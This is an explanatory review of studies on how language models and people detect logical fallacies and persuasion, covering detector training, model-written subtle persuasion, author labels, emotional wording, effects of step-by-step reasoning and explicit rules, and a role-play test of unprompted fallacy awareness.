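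Singh and colleagues warn that the 58.9% figure doesn't estimate how well a detector would work in practice, because it depends on both the model that wrote the arguments and the one that judged them. They also haven't shown that adding such arguments to a training set would improve a detector.

### Training on matched pairs

An earlier study by Singh, first author of the Scheme Foils paper, did try to correct over-flagging through training. It added GPT-4's 703 pairs of sound and fallacious arguments to CoCoLoFa's training comments. Such data is called counterfactual because each pair shows how the label would change if the reasoning were different. In theory, a classifier can't label both arguments in a pair correctly by reacting to words such as "so" or "studies", because these appear in both.

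Singh trained a model called DeBERTa with and without the pairs and tested it on the 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, that had caused so many false alarms:

| Training data | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies caught |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| CoCoLoFa and the pairs, once each | 36.0% | 100.0% |
| CoCoLoFa and the pairs, three times each | 26.7% | 95.3% |

The detector raised fewer false alarms and also caught more fallacies, so it got better at telling fallacies from other arguments and wasn't just flagging less. One argument it stopped flagging was that multiple studies show exercise improves cardiovascular health, "therefore I should start going to the gym more often". Its F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test set rose only from 86.2 to 86.6, so someone looking at that score alone would have missed the improvement.

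It is less clear that the pairing is why the classifier detected more fallacies. Some pairs differ in far more than their logic. In one pair, the sound argument says a plant died because it got no sunlight for two weeks, while the fallacious one says it died shortly after someone played rock music, "so the music must have killed it". A classifier could separate these by how plausible they are. The pairs also include fallacies that CoCoLoFa doesn't cover, such as false cause, which could explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of pairing, Singh would have needed a third classifier trained on the same number of unpaired arguments.

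Most of the 40 remaining false alarms were sound arguments that resembled a familiar fallacy. For example, the classifier treated a fair point about who had funded some research as a personal attack. Singh ran each version only once, and results for such models can vary from run to run.

For the two Llama models, the difference between prompts came almost entirely from false alarms. With the plain yes-or-no question, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 54% of the sound arguments and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74%. When they had to choose between "VALID" and "FALLACY", with a few words explaining each, they flagged 9% and 19%. A question that mentions only fallacies seems to invite the answer yes. (Singh's abstract gives the models' F1 under the plain question as 63–72%, but in the results table those are the accuracies, and the F1 scores are 73% and 78%.)

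### Persuasion written by models

If models miss manipulation because skilled human writers hide it too well, persuasion written by a model should be easier to detect. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* tested this in January 2026 with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 model-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

The researchers began with texts that people had written and labelled as persuasive. The English ones came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit debating forum. Four models then produced new versions in four ways:

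- **Paraphrase:** reword the text and keep it equally persuasive.
- **Subtle:** rewrite it so that the persuasion is harder to detect.
- **Intensified:** rewrite it to be more persuasive.
- **Open-ended:** write a short persuasive text from a one-sentence factual summary of the original.

The same four models also served as detectors, each deciding whether a text was persuasive. These are their F1 scores on the English news texts, averaged over the models that wrote them:

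| Detector | Human-written | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all the English texts, F1 fell by an average of 20% for subtle rewrites and rose by 5% for intensified rewrites and 10% for open-ended texts. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The pattern was the same in the other five languages. In German, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.72 on human writing, 0.44 on subtle rewrites and 0.94 on open-ended texts.

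Half of the texts in each test were not persuasive, so a detector that flagged every text would score 0.67. All four detectors scored below that on the subtle news texts. On the Reddit debates they scored no better than 0.67 even on human writing, which makes that third of the English results nearly useless.

The size of the collection implies that the models rewrote only the persuasive texts. If the non-persuasive half stayed the same, a detector's false alarms also stayed the same, and any change in F1 comes from how many persuasive texts it detected. GPT-4.1 Mini's scores then imply that it detected roughly 60–70% of the human-written persuasive news texts and 25–30% of the subtle rewrites.

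Persuasion in a model's paraphrase is about as hard to detect as in the human original, so human authorship isn't what makes it hard to detect. Adding a one-sentence request for subtlety makes it much harder. The detectors seem to rely on overt signs of persuasion. The intensified rewrites contain more comparatives and superlatives than the human texts, while the subtle ones contain more plain statements and uses of "might".

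Human writing skill may still matter, because the subtle rewrites began as human texts and kept their content. The models composed only the open-ended texts themselves. Those were the easiest to detect, but the models weren't told to make them subtle. A fair comparison would have people and models write subtly persuasive texts from the same summary.

Some subtle rewrites may also be less persuasive, in which case a detector that passes them isn't really wrong. Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts and agreed that about 98% met the requirements on persuasion. But they were checking whether each text followed its instructions, so they knew to look for persuasion. No unsuspecting readers saw the texts, so the results can't show whether people would notice what the models missed. The detectors are also old, and newer models may depend less on overt wording.

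### Labels that name the author

Researchers can also keep the wording the same and change what readers are told about its author. *Label Over Logic?* did this in a January 2026 experiment with 505 people in the United States. Each person read 32 CoCoLoFa comments, half of them fallacious, and rated how logically accurate the reasoning was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). One group got no information about the author. The other four were told, respectively, that all the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, and an AI with human assistance. People had actually written all of the comments with AI help.

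GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. The table shows the fallacy penalty, which is the average rating of the sound comments minus the average rating of the fallacious ones. A reader who can't tell sound comments from fallacious ones would have a penalty of 0.

| Reader | No label | Human | AI | Human with AI help | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
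| People | 1.47 | 0.42 | 1.28 | 0.49 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

People separated good comments from bad ones better than any of the three models when the comments had no label, but worse than all three when they believed a human was the main author. Every group rated the sound comments about the same, but the average rating of the fallacious ones rose from 2.40 without a label to 3.35 with the human label. The models' penalties for fallacious comments changed much less, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant.

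People's lead in the unlabelled condition is uncertain. In a comparison of different prompts, the same paper lists average ratings that imply larger penalties for the models without a label: 1.90 for Gemini, 1.35 for GPT-5.2 and 1.29 for Claude. Those figures put Gemini ahead of people. Under the human label, all three models beat people on both sets of figures.

The penalty also depends on how a reader uses the scale. Claude gave low ratings to everything, including an average of 2.94 for unlabeled sound comments, which left little room for a penalty. A small penalty therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is worse at ranking the comments.

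The researchers think the human label made people so lenient because it led them to read less critically. The groups with a mainly human author finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with about 28 for the others. They were no less confident in their ratings, so they had no obvious sense that they were missing anything. Most people would presumably assume that an unlabelled news comment came from a human anyway, so it is surprising that the label had an effect of almost a full point, and someone should try to replicate it.

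People and models also had trouble with different fallacies. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while the models rated appeals to nature and tradition more highly. A person and a model checking the same text might therefore catch more fallacies than either would alone, although the experiment didn't test this.

#### When models respond to labels too

Models' judgments do sometimes shift with a label. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people and eight models how much they trusted answers to health questions. Professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the others, and either kind could be labelled "human authored" or "AI-generated". People's ratings averaged 3.80 out of 5 under the human label and 3.67 under the AI label. All eight models also gave higher ratings under the human label, and most of the differences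 were significant. Both this experiment and the one on fallacies included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The two results are compatible because authorship is relevant to whether to trust health advice, but not to whether a comment's conclusion follows from its premises. On the Bayesian account, a better source should make a listener more confident. But the human label was a poor guide even to trust, since "human authored" doesn't mean that a doctor wrote the answer. Averaged across labels, people rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals' (3.85 against 3.62).

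Sun and colleagues also tracked where people looked. Participants looked at the text of an answer more often when it was labeled as AI, and looked at the label more when it said human. This fits the idea that people read less carefully when they see a human label, though the label affected their ratings far less than in the fallacy experiment.

### Emotional wording

A change of tone can also mislead people. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* used four models to rewrite 200 short fallacious arguments in a more emotional tone, producing 800 new versions with the same premises and conclusions. Groups of three people labelled each argument with one of five fallacy types or "none". Their F1 was 0.563 on the originals and about 14.5% lower, on average, on the emotional versions. The share of arguments they judged fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%.

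Single loaded words lowered performance more than whole added sentences did, perhaps because an added sentence leaves the original argument intact and easy to find. Qwen3-32B, one of the four models, had an F1 of only 0.380 on the versions with loaded words. Readers also did worse on arguments that made them feel fear (0.283) than on those that made them feel enjoyment (0.528), but this is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't control which emotion a reader felt.

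Some of the drop may come from changes to the argument itself. In an earlier check, the models had preserved the faulty reasoning in only 89% of cases. One rewrite turned "People who don't like K-pop are racist" into "People who hate K-pop are racist", which describes a stronger attitude. The set also contained no sound arguments, so the experiment can't rule out that emotional wording made people less willing to call anything a fallacy. The models only wrote the texts, and nobody tested whether the same wording would mislead a model judging them.

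## Experiments on step-by-step reasoning: intuition about language against explicit logic

Writing out intermediate steps helps language models with mathematics, but Li and colleagues found that it brought no stable improvement on FLUB, their collection of trick texts from a Chinese joke forum. They suggest that such texts depend little on logic and "require more intuition about the language".

### How strong the FLUB evidence is

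Li and colleagues gave 13 models the posts with and without a request to reason step by step. With the request, six models got better at choosing the right explanation from four options and seven got worse. GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 79.4% to 82.7%, and ERNIE-Bot 4.0's fell from 75.7% to 71.3%.

Sorting the models by size (the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts) makes the results look less random:

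| Models | Improved | Got worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models with 6–7 billion parameters | 0 | 4 | −3.7 points |
| Open models with 13–72 billion parameters | 4 | 0 | +1.3 points |
| Commercial models | 2 | 3 | −3.2 points |

If the posts needed intuition instead of logic, step-by-step reasoning should have helped neither large nor small models. Li and colleagues also give a simpler explanation that fits the difference between the large and small open models, which is that small models reason too badly to benefit. A model that makes a mistake in one step will usually build on it in the next.

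Most of the changes are also small. FLUB has 834 posts, and two runs on that many questions can differ by about four points by chance. GPT-4-Turbo's gain amounts to 28 posts and ERNIE-Bot 4.0's loss to 36. The exception is ERNIE-Bot 3.5, which fell from 52.8% to 38.4% and accounts for nearly all of the commercial models' average loss. It may have handled the one reasoning prompt badly.

The other two tasks give the hypothesis less support. With reasoning, all 13 models got better at naming the type of trick, though their scores started very low, and nine got higher marks for their written explanations. Eleven of the 13 improved on the overall score that Li and colleagues compute from the three tasks.

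The multiple-choice format might explain why the first task was different. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character believes or wants. The models often worked backwards from the options to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reach an answer first and then match it to an option. FLUB's wrong options imitate models' typical mistakes, so a model that works backwards from them could easily justify a wrong one. An easy test would be to hide the options until the model has explained the post.

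### What "intuition" could mean

Li and colleagues don't define intuition, and their posts suggest at least three meanings.

One process is quickly recognizing that something is odd. In one post, Officer Wang shoots the hostage and saves the robber, who could have been killed at any moment. Most readers will notice that the roles are reversed before they can say what a police officer's duties are.

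Another intuition about language is a sense of what a speaker means. In one post, the writer tests a friend's knee reflex with a hammer, reports that the leg has never lifted since, and is amazed at how slow the reflex is. The reader infers that the writer has broken the friend's leg. One model's explanation of the post mentioned exaggeration and possible nerve trouble but not the broken leg.

The last is familiarity with a genre. The claim that anyone who drinks an '82 Lafite will live to at least 82 is easier to recognize as a joke if the reader knows that people on the Chinese internet often joke about this wine. Regular visitors to the forum also know that every post has a catch.

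A program that learns to predict the next word should acquire several kinds of intuition about language. It should assign a low probability to "the hostage" after "Officer Wang shot", because it has learned what usually follows. It should be especially good at recognizing genres, which are largely regularities in wording. Inferring what a speaker means is harder, because it depends on beliefs that the text may never mention, but the training data contains many replies from people who understood what was implied.

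The same skill can also mislead a model. A nervous beginner's question about swimming resembles thousands of sincere questions, which people usually answer with advice. When GPT-4-Turbo was given the joke post about leaving your head on the shore, it offered advice on breath control, which is a good prediction of how a helpful person would answer a sincere question.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found something like intuition in early ChatGPT models, using cognitive reflection problems, which tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. Reasoning helped the models avoid such traps, yet they still solved most of the problems when the prompt demanded the shortest possible answer. The paper attributes this to "well-developed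 intuition", but familiarity with such puzzles, which are common online, could equally explain it.

### Tasks on which reasoning harms people too

The best support for the intuition hypothesis comes from psychology. In an artificial grammar task, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people generally do well at this but get worse when they have to put their reasoning into words. It cites experiments in which language models' scores also fell when they reasoned first. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), verbal reasoning also makes both people and models worse at recognising faces and at learning categories that have exceptions.

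Verbal reasoning can disrupt some kinds of knowledge in both people and models, and some of that knowledge may be closely related to language. Learning an artificial grammar seems to rely on sensitivity to which items occur together, and the same sensitivity may underlie our grasp of word meaning.

But hardly anyone can state the rules behind an artificial grammar's letter strings, while anyone who gets a trick text like the swimming joke can explain it in a sentence. FLUB's annotators wrote such an explanation for every post. If putting thoughts into words does any harm here, it probably interferes with first noticing the trick, not with understanding it afterward.

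Too much reasoning can also reduce accuracy even on tasks that need it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy commonly rises with reasoning length, peaks and then falls. This pattern alone is weak evidence that length causes errors, because models write more about questions that are hard for them. In the theory-of-mind study, however, limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the failures, so length was probably part of the cause.

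### Overanalysis on SmartyPat-Bench

Xu and colleagues conclude from their Reddit jokes that excessive reasoning harms detection, while structured reasoning improves classification. Their results include three pairs of related models, one with reasoning and one without:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Detection (F1) | Right type anywhere in the list | Ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.93 → about 0.85 | 49% → 47% | −174 → −129 |
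| GPT-4o → o3-mini | about 0.85 → 0.89 | 41% → 38% | −126 → −8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 0.87 → 0.86 | 45% → 52% | −254 → −236 |

The detection scores don't show that reasoning hurts performance in general. The DeepSeek model with reasoning scored much lower than the one without, while the OpenAI model with reasoning scored higher than its counterpart. Claude's score dropped only slightly with reasoning, and this is the only comparison that tests the same model in both modes. If Claude missed no fallacies in either mode, its drop amounts to about 13 extra false alarms on 502 sound sentences. Across all nine models, those with reasoning averaged about 0.87 and those without about 0.88.

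Some models may well overanalyse, but the prompt also hinted that every sentence contained an error, and a model that thinks for longer has more chances to find one. The same amount of thinking might do no harm after a neutral question.

Whether reasoning improved classification depends on the scoring rule. The ranked score adds 1 if the first label is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong, then adds or subtracts a half for the second label, a third for the third, and so on. A right label followed by two wrong ones therefore earns 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17. By this rule, reasoning helped in all three pairs. When an answer counted as correct if the right type appeared anywhere in the list, reasoning helped only Claude.

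Much of o3-mini's lead probably comes from giving fewer labels, 1,139 in total against GPT-4o's 1,382. On the sentences that Xu and colleagues generated with logical rules, Claude's ranked score was worse with thinking (−89) than without (−62). They also didn't vary how structured the reasoning was, so they can't show that structure helped.

### Switching thinking on and off in newer models

Many recent models can answer with or without thinking first, which allows a fairer comparison. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense trick questions, found that extended thinking improved answers to questions about what somebody means in a social situation. It worsened answers to questions about naive physics and scope, meaning how much of a sentence a word such as "not" or "only" applies to. The paper's explanation is that the model's first answer is sometimes right, and further thinking gives it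 a chance to change that answer.

This counts somewhat against the intuition hypothesis, because thinking helped with sensing what people mean, which is the most natural reading of "intuition about the language". The questions also did not depend much on a feel for one particular language. Scores in Chinese were on average only 2.6 points lower than in English, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher in Chinese.

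Thinking seems to change how models read words such as "some" and "or". "Some of the students passed" normally suggests that not all of them did, although it is literally true if they all passed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models read both words literally. The paper predicted the opposite effect for hints that depend on the situation, such as a reference letter that praises James only for being punctual and polite. Thinking would then bring the model closer to what the writer meant. This would fit the BrainBench result and mean that thinking can make a model more literal about some wording and less literal about other wording.

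Neither change guarantees that a model will check the evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how far models trust sources that look sound but aren't, using four models with thinking on and off. The table shows how much more influence a source had when it described a plausible method than when it gave minimal detail, on the study's own index:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
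| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

A plausible-looking method is often a good reason to trust a source, so the effect is not a mistake in itself. But sources with specious numbers had almost the same influence. With or without thinking, the models discounted a source only when its method was specious.

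Walton's theory predicts that slow, deliberate checking will catch bad appeals to expertise. These results don't refute the theory, because a model can write at length about a claim without working through the critical questions or checking whether the numbers behind the claim make sense.

### Giving models explicit rules

Researchers can supply the right questions if models don't generate them on their own. *Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) turns the definitions of 232 fallacies into short lists of yes-or-no questions, with the answers expected if the fallacy is present. One example is the accent fallacy, which changes a statement's meaning by stressing a different word.

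Suppose an editor tells her staff, "We never print *unchecked* rumours." A reporter passes this on as "She says we never *print* unchecked rumours, so the website is fine." The four questions for the accent fallacy apply as follows:

1. **Is there an original statement?** Yes, the editor's rule.
2. **Does the original put emphasis somewhere?** Yes, on "unchecked".
3. **Does someone reinterpret it with the emphasis on another word?** Yes, the reporter stresses "print".
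4. **Does the shift change the meaning?** Yes. The editor wanted staff to check rumours, but the reporter's version only keeps them out of the paper.

All four answers match, so the procedure returns "accent fallacy". A longer version also has the model look up which fallacies are easily confused with its first choice. One of these is contextomy, or quoting out of context. The reporter repeated the whole sentence and changed only the stress, so the answer remains "accent fallacy".

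Wang and colleagues tested the method on one example of each fallacy. These are the percentages of correct names:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 42.2 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Sorting in three stages | 25.9 | 25.9 | 24.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 55.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| Questions and a list of similar fallacies | 62.9 | 47.8 | 52.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 20.7 points for Claude comes from the last row. The questions alone raised Claude's score by 13 points and lowered the other two models' scores. The list of similar fallacies gave the models some unfair help. The researchers built it from mistakes that models had made on the same 232 examples, so it often pointed from a model's earlier wrong answer to the right one. The models would have to be tested on new examples to find out how much of the gain is real.

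The three-stage method did worst. A model first decided whether the fallacy was formal or informal, then chose a subcategory, and finally named the fallacy. Most errors came at the second stage, and the models rarely went back to correct them, although the instructions allowed it. Breaking a judgment into explicit steps can therefore carry an early mistake through to the final answer.

It is also unclear how far the models followed the questions, because they had to work through up to 232 lists silently in a single response. When the researchers asked about each fallacy separately, accuracy rose from about 55% to 67%, but they could test only 27 examples this way, which took two days.

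The questions also depend on a feel for language. The italics in the editor's sentence make the second question easy, but in plain text a reader has to work out where the stress would fall. All four answers would still be yes if the reporter were obviously joking, because the questions identify a type of move without showing that anyone is making a bad argument. Every example in the test was a fallacy, so the test didn't show whether the questions can separate fallacies from harmless text.

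### Patterns taken from examples

Papadopulos and colleagues derived their rules from examples instead of definitions. Llama 3.3 70B first explained why each training example in the LOGIC collection was a fallacy. The reasoning model o4-mini then extracted patterns from the examples and explanations, replacing the specific content with placeholders but keeping telltale phrases. This produced about three to six patterns per class, such as "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven."

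Adding these patterns to the prompt raised o4-mini's accuracy from 61.7% to 72.2% and GPT-4o's from 62.7% to 73.2%. Four other models gained 5.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Adding standard logical forms from a website about fallacies helped much less, raising o4-mini to 63.2% and GPT-4o to 65.4%. Typical wording and context seem to matter more than the argument's logical form.

Giving models similar examples worked nearly as well as giving them patterns. When the prompt included the most similar labelled example from each class, o4-mini reached 70.2% and GPT-4o 71.3%. The researchers also chose examples by structure alone, using versions of the texts with the content hidden, so that "Every time I wear this necklace, I pass my exams" kept little more than "every time". These examples helped all six models less, though the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Errors in hiding the content may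 explain part of the gap, but the result still suggests that models benefit from a familiar-sounding example at least as much as from an abstract structure.

In one version that asked for more explicit logic, the model had to write out the argument's logical form, match the form to a pattern and then name the fallacy. Five of the six models did worse than when they matched the argument to a pattern directly, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 71.5% to 62.2%. The models often wrote a poor logical form or picked a pattern that didn't fit it.

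A model can match an argument to a sensible pattern and still disagree with the answer key. In one example from LOGIC, a doctor defends a treatment for pancreatitis because the department has used it for years and is satisfied with the results. o4-mini matched this to the pattern "many people do X, so X must be good". The answer key labels it "irrelevant authority", but the pattern for that class requires someone to claim authority on an unrelated subject, and the doctor is talking about medicine. The model's answer fits the text at least as well as the official one.

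Patterns also helped least with the fallacies that should most require a feel for language. Scores were about 22% lower for classes that depend on context and meaning, including red herring and equivocation, than for classes with a clearer structure. GPT-4.1 mini identified no equivocations. On election debates, patterns from LOGIC did not help o4-mini, which scored 65.5% with them and 67.3% without.

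### Fallacies that models commit themselves

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the erotetic theory of reasoning to study errors in models' own reasoning. According to the theory, people treat a premise with several alternatives as a question and the next premise as a hint about the answer, then keep the alternative that best matches the hint and drop the rest, sometimes too early.

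Here is one of the theory's standard problems:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

About 60% of people say yes. Sally's king matches the first alternative, so they stop considering the second. But Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack, and then Mary doesn't need to have an ace.

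The researchers used a computer program to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and set them in invented worlds so that models couldn't have memorised them. In one, an alchemist studies two substances, cosmic dust and vital mercury. Either the dust transmutes and the mercury bends time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that the dust grants immortality. The prompt asks what follows, if anything. It doesn't follow that the mercury affects spirits, although that answer is tempting. The dust could both transmute and grant immortality while the mercury only bends time.

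The 38 models, none newer than spring 2025, gave logically correct answers 41% of the time on average. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate, but a larger share of their errors were the ones the theory predicts. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.49 for the 19 models with an estimate of the computing power used in training.

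Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and the total number of fallacies it committed, so the results don't show that better models commit more fallacies. The lack of improvement in accuracy is also hard to interpret. Any conclusion that follows from the premises counts as correct, even one that just repeats a premise, so a trivial answer could score better than an ambitious one. The models with built-in reasoning could use only 2,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) for thinking, and current models might do much better with a higher limit.

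Reversing the order of the premises also turned between 20% and 88% of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. People also show order effects. According to the theory, this is because a hint can't eliminate an alternative they haven't yet heard. Some of the answers would probably have changed on a second run in the original order, so the true effect may be smaller.

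These fallacies may come from reading the premises the way a good listener would. In conversation, someone who mentions Sally's king right after the two alternatives is presumably telling you which one is true. Grice's maxim of relevance supports that reading, although it doesn't follow logically from the premises. If better models have a better sense of what speakers mean, they might make this mistake for the same reason people do. Richardson and colleagues don't claim any particular cause, and they compared the models with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems.

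#### Committing a fallacy and detecting one

A model commits a fallacy when it draws a bad conclusion itself. A model asked to detect fallacies starts with someone else's finished argument, and the question usually hints that something may be wrong. The model can then concentrate on a single step, but it can also make a different kind of mistake by rejecting a good argument.

The two tasks also require different knowledge. Solving the card problem takes careful tracking of alternatives but no knowledge of the world. To reject a talk-show host's word on glaciers, a reader needs to know who studies glaciers, and skill with "either" and "or" helps little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed almost none of the fallacies in SmartyPat-Bench, but it committed enough fallacies in the 383 problems to show a clear effect of premise order. The material differs too much to compare these two results directly. A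 better test would add the tempting conclusion to each of the 383 problems and ask the same models whether it follows.

### How far the contrast holds

Intuition and logic better describe two stages of one task than two kinds of text. A reader first has to notice that something is off and then work out what it is. If a model fails at the first stage and accepts a faulty premise, reasoning can't make up for it, because the model will reason carefully from that premise. Once the model doubts the premise, reasoning can find the fault, but it can also invent one if the prompt states that there is a fault to find.

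The hypothesis has little support if it means that trick texts need intuition and other tasks need logic. Larger open models gained slightly from reasoning on FLUB itself, and thinking helped with speakers' intentions on BrainBench. The explicit procedures also still depended on judgments about stress, relevance and meaning for which there were no explicit rules.

The hypothesis is also partly about people, but none of these studies timed people on trick texts or asked them to reason aloud. If readers did as well in five seconds as in a minute, and worse when they had to explain each step as they went, that would be much stronger evidence for intuition than any of the model scores.

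## Noticing a fallacy without being asked: role-play, debate and tests of public chatbots

A user who asks a chatbot whether an argument is fallacious has already hinted that it may be. Most users instead repeat a bad argument because they believe it or want the chatbot to agree. Researchers have tested how models respond without that hint by having them play characters who hear a fallacy, arguing with them about facts they otherwise get right, and asking public chatbots about false news stories.

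### Role-play with a hidden fallacy

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, present a Chinese test called ISFallacy. In one scene, a farmer wants to sell a new variety of apple in bulk and cites good feedback from ten customers. The model plays the buyer, and nobody mentions fallacies. The test has two stages:

1. **Conversation.** The model replies to the farmer in character, over three turns.
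2. **Interview.** An interviewer playing a close friend asks whether the model would do what the speaker wants (here, buy the apples) and why.

GPT-4-Turbo then judges whether the model showed awareness of the fallacy. The model can do this by pointing out that there is a fallacy, naming its type, or explaining what is wrong with the reasoning. For example, a buyer who objects that ten customers can't represent the whole market counts as aware, but one who calls the bulk purchase "a rational choice" does not.

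GPT-4-Turbo also drafted the scenes. Three annotators with master's degrees dropped about 12% of them and substantially rewrote a third of the rest, leaving 1,260 scenes, or 210 for each of six fallacies. The dataset's advertised size of about 50,000 comes from combining every scene with five relationships and eight personality traits. The percentages in the main results are consistent with testing on the original 1,260 scenes.

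| Model | Aware in conversation | Aware after the interview | Fallacies flagged when asked | Type named when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.6% | 21.4% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 18.7% | 27.1% | 94.3% | 78.6% |
| GLM-4 | 14.0% | 31.8% | 59.5% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.4% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.0% | 52.7% | 92.9% | 81.1% |

#### How much of the gap is real

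Niu and colleagues compare an average detection F1 of 88.5 with an average awareness rate of 34.2%, a gap of 54 points. But the detection test seems to have contained no sound arguments. All 1,260 scenes contain a fallacy, the paper describes no others, and every F1 score is what a model would get if its precision were perfect. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 69.6% of the fallacies, for instance, and 2 × 0.696 / (1 + 0.696) gives its published F1 of 82.1. (The paper lists a precision of 69.6% too, which doesn't fit that F1.)

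A model that answered yes every time would therefore have scored 100%. It is fairer to compare awareness with the share of fallacies that the models flagged, which averages 80.5%. This reduces the gap to 46 percentage points, some of which may come from a tendency to answer yes.

The classification results are better evidence, because a habit of saying yes doesn't help a model choose among six types. Guessing would get about 17% right, and the models averaged 71%. So they could identify most of these fallacies when told that one was present, but they brought up only about a third of them unprompted. There is a real gap between the two, but this test isn't enough to determine its size.

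#### What a model's silence means

A model gets credit for noticing a fallacy only if it says so, which means that one that notices but tactfully keeps quiet scores the same as one that was fooled. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one scene, Anna asks her friend Lynn to swap a rare album for some art books, saying that she has been through a lot lately and that the album is like "a beam of light" to her. This is labelled an appeal to emotion, but a friend's distress is arguably a good reason to give her an album. In another, a manager wants the most experienced staff to take on the hardest problems because they handled such problems more efficiently on earlier projects. This is labelled a faulty generalization, though many people would call it sensible management.

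In the interview, where the model can speak more freely, awareness was 8 to 18 points higher. GLM-4 mentioned only 0.5% of emotional appeals when talking to the person making them, but 21% once the friend had asked about its decision. The models therefore left some fallacies unmentioned in the conversations out of tact, or at least because they had no occasion to object.

The effect of personality was larger still. On 540 scenes, GPT-4-Turbo showed awareness about 26% of the time with no assigned personality. The rate rose to 60% when its character was "critical" and fell to 9% for "submissive" and 5% for "insecure". One word in a prompt can't teach a model logic, so much of the low baseline must reflect how the model plays its character. When an insecure character challenges nobody, the model may be playing the role well. The test includes no sound arguments, so it can't show whether a critical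 character would object to those too.

The scoring rule also matters. In ISFallacy, a model that is still only asking questions after three turns counts as unaware. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a more lenient rule for conversations in which a user insists on a false claim. A model passes if it acknowledges the user's view without agreeing, or asks for a source without endorsing the claim.

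Niu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that requires the model to point out the fallacy, name its type, explain the faulty reasoning and say when the fallacy occurs. DeepSeek-R1's final rate fell from 52.7% to 36.9%, and its rate in conversation alone from 36.0% to 2.1%. The researchers take this as a sign that the problem is deeper than the main results suggest, though people buying apples would rarely name and define the farmer's fallacy either.

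Nobody gave people the same roles to play, so the models' low scores on ISFallacy are no evidence that people would do better. People might score low too, since most sometimes let a friend's bad argument pass.

#### Emotional and cooperative scenes

Niu and colleagues break down the results by fallacy and setting for every model except DeepSeek-R1. On average, the other four showed awareness of 18% of appeals to emotion and 51% of false dilemmas. (The paper's text names straw man and red herring as the easiest types. In its tables, false dilemma comes first for every model, and red herring is among the hardest.)

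Awareness also depended on the kind of scene:

| Setting | Average awareness |
|---|---|
| Conflict | 41% |
| Competition | 36% |
| Exchange | 27% |
| Cooperation | 24% |
| Accommodation, where each side gives something up | 20% |

Niu and colleagues suggest that models are more alert to fallacies in confrontation and less alert in cooperation. Another explanation is that models object more in a quarrel because people in a quarrel are expected to object. The arguments also differ between settings, and some may be easier to fault. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put the same fallacy into both a quarrel and a joint project.

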